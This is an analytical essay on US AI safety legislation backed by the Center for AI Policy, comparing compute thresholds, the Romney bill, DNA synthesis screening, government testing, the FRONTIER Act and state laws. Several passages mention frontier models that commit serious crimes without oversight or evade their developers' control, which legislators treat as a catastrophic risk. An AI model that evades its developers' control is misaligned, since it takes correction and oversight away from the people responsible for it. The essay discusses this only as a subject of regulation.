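Under the 2024 bill, a biology model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would at first have counted as low concern, with no registration or tests. The bill's definition of low concern excludes systems whose capabilities are likely to pose major security risks, but the initial FLOP rule applied regardless of capability. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its threshold for other models.

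A larger biology model would have had to undergo the monthly tests, but tests written for chatbots don't work on a program that produces DNA sequences, so the agency would have needed separate ones.

The 2025 bill widens the gap. It exempts models that are cheap to train and "narrow AI with limited applications", so a specialized biology model could qualify on either ground. Green-Lowe's example of an attack begins with terrorists using AI to generate a dangerous protein sequence, and his bill could exempt the tools best suited to that step. The bill's auditors could still check whether a covered general-purpose model helps novices use such tools. DNA synthesis screening, which CAIP also supported, could catch an order for a dangerous sequence whichever model designed it. The administrator might use the power to change technical thresholds to lower the spending limit, but that power less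 clearly covers the exemption for narrow AI, because the exemption is a category rather than a number.

Jules Robins, who read the 2024 bill at Mowshowitz's request, found a related gap. Robins worried that a developer might train a powerful model for a narrow task, such as predicting supply and demand, and end up with a system that had much broader abilities. The bill offered a fast-track form of under two pages for uses such as weather forecasting, fraud detection and search engines. Mowshowitz argued that eligibility for this form should depend mostly on what the system can do, not on what its developer plans to use it for. That seems right for biology too, because a model built for a good purpose, such as designing vaccines, may also have dangerous abilities.

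### Objections to the agency's powers

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means the government blocks speech before publication, which American courts rarely permit. The objection is strong if releasing a model is a form of speech, but requiring approval before sale is ordinary regulation if a model is more like a new drug. Duffield did not argue the point in his brief statement, and Mowshowitz dismissed the objection as crying wolf without settling the matter. CAIP's drafters prepared for a constitutional challenge by including a clause directing courts to amend an unconstitutional provision, rather than strike it down, if striking it would leave the law ineffective.

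Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made a more detailed case in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He wrote that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", that open-source projects would have to verify and track their users, and that the administrator could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe (2024) called this "deeply misleading" in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*.

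Green-Lowe said that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. By Mowshowitz's account, they qualify for the fast-track form, a short application that is not quite an exemption. The burden would have been small, and a weather model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would have had none. Chilson's phrase makes the burden on weather forecasters sound much heavier than that.

Green-Lowe denied Chilson's claim about tracking users of open-source projects, and pointed out that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. Neither point addresses the tracking claim. Mowshowitz found that the criteria for high-concern models include knowing customers' real identities and having a plan for traceability. An open-source project at that level would apparently lose points for failing to track its users, though most open-source projects would never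 reach that level.

Green-Lowe made a more substantial correction about the emergency powers, writing that they would lapse after two months without the president's approval. The six-month figure could still be correct as the maximum with approval, but the administrator could not then keep the powers for that long alone.

His letter does not answer several of Chilson's criticisms. One is that the administrator could easily tighten rules but would struggle to loosen them, which would make it harder to exempt harmless models caught by an outdated threshold. Mowshowitz noticed the same tendency in the yearly review of the high-concern thresholds, which would check whether they were adequate but not whether they were still necessary. Chilson also objected that anyone who sold or transported a single covered chip without the right form would commit a crime. Green-Lowe says that in the 2025 version,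 only wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialized chips in a quarter would have to report.

Mowshowitz supported much of the bill but thought it too soft on open weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot trace users, shut the model down or prevent harmful fine-tuning, so it would fail most of the deployment criteria. Mowshowitz concluded that open weights for a high-concern model should be illegal. CAIP's drafters instead told panels to weigh the danger of a model nobody can recall against the benefits of open development, and ruled out automatic decisions. Mowshowitz has the better argument for a model that gives serious help with biological weapons, because a mistaken release could not be undone. Green-Lowe's promise to Reason that regulators would not disadvantage open approaches makes the problem worse.

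The 2024 bill would also have done little about foreign models. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB*, who admitted not having read the bill, complained that it seemed to treat America as the only country that builds AI. The deployment criteria included a plan to keep models out of places without adequate safety laws, but that would restrict only exports. Someone in the United States could still download an open model such as China's Kimi K2.5. Using a frontier model without a permit would have been a misdemeanor, which is unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack.

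## The federal bills CAIP backed, and what followed

CAIP also endorsed bills written by members of Congress. Of these, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* was the closest to CAIP's own permit system. Senator Mitt Romney of Utah introduced it on December 19, 2024, with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It would have allowed a federal official to block the release of a frontier model, but only over CBRN or cyber risks.

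### The Romney bill

The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, people in the United States could use it, and it was either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations. Llama 3.1 fell well short of that threshold, as do most specialized biology models, even though the definition named biology. The Secretary of Commerce would recommend any changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, but only Congress could make them.

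A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would design a test, and developers would run it on their own models. *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (Office of Sen. Angus King, 2024) calls this a "take-home test". The developer would submit the results with written notice of a planned release. The head of the office could then open a review lasting up to 90 days and forbid the release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks. The office would have to explain a ban, and the developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary.

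The test was supposed to measure something close to uplift. The office would first set a baseline for how well a person could create a CBRN or cyber threat without a frontier model covered by the bill. The test would then look for danger above that baseline. This avoids the problem with the word "uniquely" in Meta's old policy. A company could not excuse its model by saying a rival's covered model was just as helpful, because the baseline excludes both. Smaller models would still count toward the baseline, so it would rise as they improved.

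The bill barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk. CAIP's founders worried most about AI that escapes human control, but the office could only study such dangers and report on them to Congress.

King's office and Green-Lowe both wrote that the Romney bill contained a presumption of approval. The phrase does not appear in the bill, but it describes the arrangement fairly well, because a developer could release a model unless the reviewing office forbade it. CAIP's own draft, by contrast, barred developers from releasing a covered model without a permit. The Romney bill also did not explicitly require developers to wait for the review to finish, though the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. Without a waiting period, a company could give notice, publish a model's weights the next day, and learn two months later that the office had forbidden the release,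 when nobody could recall the copies.

Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would have faced up to 10 years in prison. Breaking any other rule in the bill, for instance by releasing a model without notice, could have cost up to $1 million a day.

### Green-Lowe's summary of it

Green-Lowe's statement appeared the next day in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). He called the measure "the first federal bill to provide for robust oversight of frontier AI systems". He described its purpose and the 90-day deadline correctly but got several details wrong.

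He wrote that a Senate-confirmed Assistant Secretary would lead the office, but the bill specifies an Under Secretary, a higher rank. He also described a team of 50 technical experts, but in the bill 50 is the maximum number of people the office could hire outside normal civil service rules. Eight named agencies would also each lend it at least one employee. The staff had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The list omits chemistry, which is odd for a bill that covers chemical weapons, though the Under Secretary could have added it.

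Green-Lowe wrote that the bill imposed jail time and daily fines for "known violations", but only the jail time required a knowing violation. He also praised the rules requiring sellers of advanced AI hardware to identify their customers, without mentioning that they applied only to sales to foreigners and so would have missed a terrorist group using an American buyer. These mistakes don't change the bill's basic outline, but a Senate aide who relied on his statement would have misdescribed its provisions.

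Green-Lowe's boldest claim was that the bill "buys us a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation", but he estimated neither the security nor the cost. "Little cost" is a defensible forecast for most releases. The bill would have affected very few companies, King's office described the models it covered as "still yet to be developed", and most of them would presumably have passed review. "No cost" is not defensible, because developers would also have had to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and for adversarial testing during training. A company that lost its first review, asked for another and then appealed could have waited about nine months, which is a long time in this industry.

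It is harder to judge how much security the bill would have provided. Developers would have run the test themselves, so the office would have depended on their honesty and skill, although it could have demanded further materials. The bill authorized $50 million for the whole operation. Still, it would have given a national security official with access to classified intelligence the legal power to stop a release, which no such official had in 2024.

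Romney introduced the bill two weeks before the 118th Congress ended, and it died in the Senate Commerce Committee. Green-Lowe had acknowledged that it came too late to pass and called it a blueprint for 2025. The Center for AI Policy later wrote on its endorsements page that Romney's retirement had "somewhat overshadowed" the bill, and urged other leaders in Congress to take it up.

### Screening orders for DNA

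All of these rules apply to the developer of a model. An attacker can avoid them by using a foreign model, an older one, or an open one with its safeguards removed, but might still have to buy DNA, with any model or none. CAIP therefore had good reason to endorse the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, from Representative Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat. Her bill dealt with the companies that make genetic material to order.

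The bill would have had NIST develop technical standards for screening. A seller who checks orders carefully loses business to one who doesn't, and a common test would let customers and regulators tell the two apart. But a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. Caraveo lost her seat in November 2024, and Congress did not pass the bill.

The federal government has instead used its research money as leverage. In 2024, the White House science office issued a framework under which scientists with federal life science funding would buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders and customers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His *AI Action Plan* that July also called for compulsory screening by suppliers of federally funded institutions, with enforcement rather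 than voluntary promises. By the end of 2025, Congress had not extended the duty to every seller, so buyers without federal funding could still order from companies that do not screen.

Even a universal screening rule would have limits. Software that compares orders with known dangerous sequences may miss a new one, which is a growing problem if AI can design proteins unlike any in nature. Someone who obtains a natural sample of a pathogen may not need to order anything. Still, screening is the measure on CAIP's list that best fits Green-Lowe's example of an attack, in which terrorists order their material by mail.

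### Testing by the government

CAIP also made smaller requests, most of them about the government's ability to test models. The earliest concerned the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Senator Maria Cantwell and three colleagues introduced in April 2024. In the *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024), Green-Lowe said CAIP was "thrilled" that the bill would create testbeds, or shared testing facilities, for biological, cyber and nuclear threats. But he objected that its standards were entirely voluntary. He argued that if companies were free to ignore best practices, some would cut corners to reach the market first.

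His objection was sound, but a testbed is useful even without a mandate, because an agency with its own facilities can find out what a model does without relying on the developer's account. Under a voluntary system, the agency still can't make a reluctant company hand over its model. The bill did not become law.

CAIP also wanted Congress to give AISI a basis in law, and repeated the request after the institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Commerce Department had set up AISI in 2023 without an act of Congress, so a later administration could shrink, rename or close it. CAIP endorsed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, proposed by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would have written a testing center at NIST into law, but it also failed.

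Early in 2025, after reports that the Trump administration planned mass layoffs at AISI, CAIP called the plans "an alarming threat" to the country's ability to develop responsible AI. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety." The new center still evaluated models for national security risks, and the department named biosecurity and chemical weapons among its priorities, but the tests remained voluntary.

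In March 2025, CAIP responded to a White House request for ideas for an AI action plan by calling for mandatory third-party national security audits. It also commented on AISI's draft voluntary guidelines for managing the misuse of powerful models. In the plan it published in July 2025, the White House told CAISI to evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers but did not make audits mandatory. A year later, an executive order set up federal reviews of frontier models, but these were also voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

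### The FRONTIER Act

A proposal for compulsory audits returned to Congress a year after CAIP had shut down most of its work. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. Obernolte had sponsored a bill that CAIP endorsed, but that is not evidence that CAIP shaped this one.

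It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its requirements increase with the size of the developer. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Size, over the past three years | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework and hire an outsider every year to check compliance with it |
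| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier to assess whether risks are acceptable |

CAIP's 2025 draft exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training but didn't make clear how to calculate that spending. The FRONTIER Act is more precise, since it totals three years of spending on AI development by the company and its affiliates.

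The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below the events CAIP spoke of, which could kill millions. The definition covers models that give help that is "not publicly available" with a CBRN or cyber weapon. It also covers models that commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight or evade their developers' control, a danger the Romney bill left out.

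The bill excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so, as in the Romney bill, a company can't defend itself by citing a rival chatbot. The exclusion makes sense for a fact in a textbook. It is less clear how it applies when every fact is public but the model assembles them, spots the user's mistakes and explains what to try next. Such coaching is a large part of what uplift studies try to measure, and a developer could argue that the exclusion covers it. A sensible regulator would answer that the coaching itself is not publicly available, but the bill does not settle the dispute.

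### Verifiers and emergency orders

Green-Lowe wanted audits that a developer could not easily ignore, and the FRONTIER Act comes close to providing them for the largest companies. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers after finding them independent of the AI industry and their methods adequate. Verifiers would have access to unredacted records at any time. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, which could include biological weapons, would advise on licenses.

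A developer would still hire its own verifier, so it might be tempted to choose a lenient one. The main deterrent is that a verifier would lose its license if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find. But the deterrent works only if someone discovers the failure, and a weapons risk may stay hidden until an attack.

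The FRONTIER Act's standard is weaker than the one in CAIP's draft, which required auditors to certify that safeguards were enough to prevent catastrophic outcomes. Under the FRONTIER Act, protection is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model adds a one in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so a model with $50 billion in expected benefits would pass, even though a cheap safeguard might have removed most of the danger. A verifier could recommend that safeguard, but the definition alone does not require it. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of an attack, and the uplift studies so far are much too uncertain to supply a reliable figure.

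The two proposals differ most over who has to act before a release. CAIP would have made the developer wait for a permit, while the FRONTIER Act would let the developer go ahead unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could cost $10 million a day, ten times the maximum in the Romney bill.

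These orders reach further than Romney's bans because they cover models that a company uses only internally. They would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. When the Secretary could use them depends on the meaning of "imminent", which the drafters define as "present or impending". Because a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, an aggressive Secretary could apply the power to any model that gives serious help with weapons, while a cautious one might wait for signs of an actual plot, which would be too late for a model with open weights.

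Like CAIP's 2025 draft, the FRONTIER Act does little about specialized biology models, because it covers only models with broad training data and general outputs. CAIP's draft would have let its administrator raise or lower the technical thresholds, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary only raise them. If better training methods produced a dangerous model below the threshold, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

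### Where federal and state law stand

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's six sponsors, had pressed for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing AI systems, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and continued opposition to regulation from Trump. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

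OpenAI is an important supporter of the bill and endorsed its independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for a competing bipartisan bill, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

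States have moved faster. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, counts expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027, also requires published safety frameworks but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

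The Illinois audits are the closest any American government has come to enacting CAIP's proposal, but the FRONTIER Act could displace them. One clause would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office names all three state laws as its targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to that clause and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers to report violations. Such a channel is especially important for weapons risks, because a company's own staff may be the first to know that a dangerous test result has gone unreported. CAIP had endorsed a separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley to protect AI whistleblowers.
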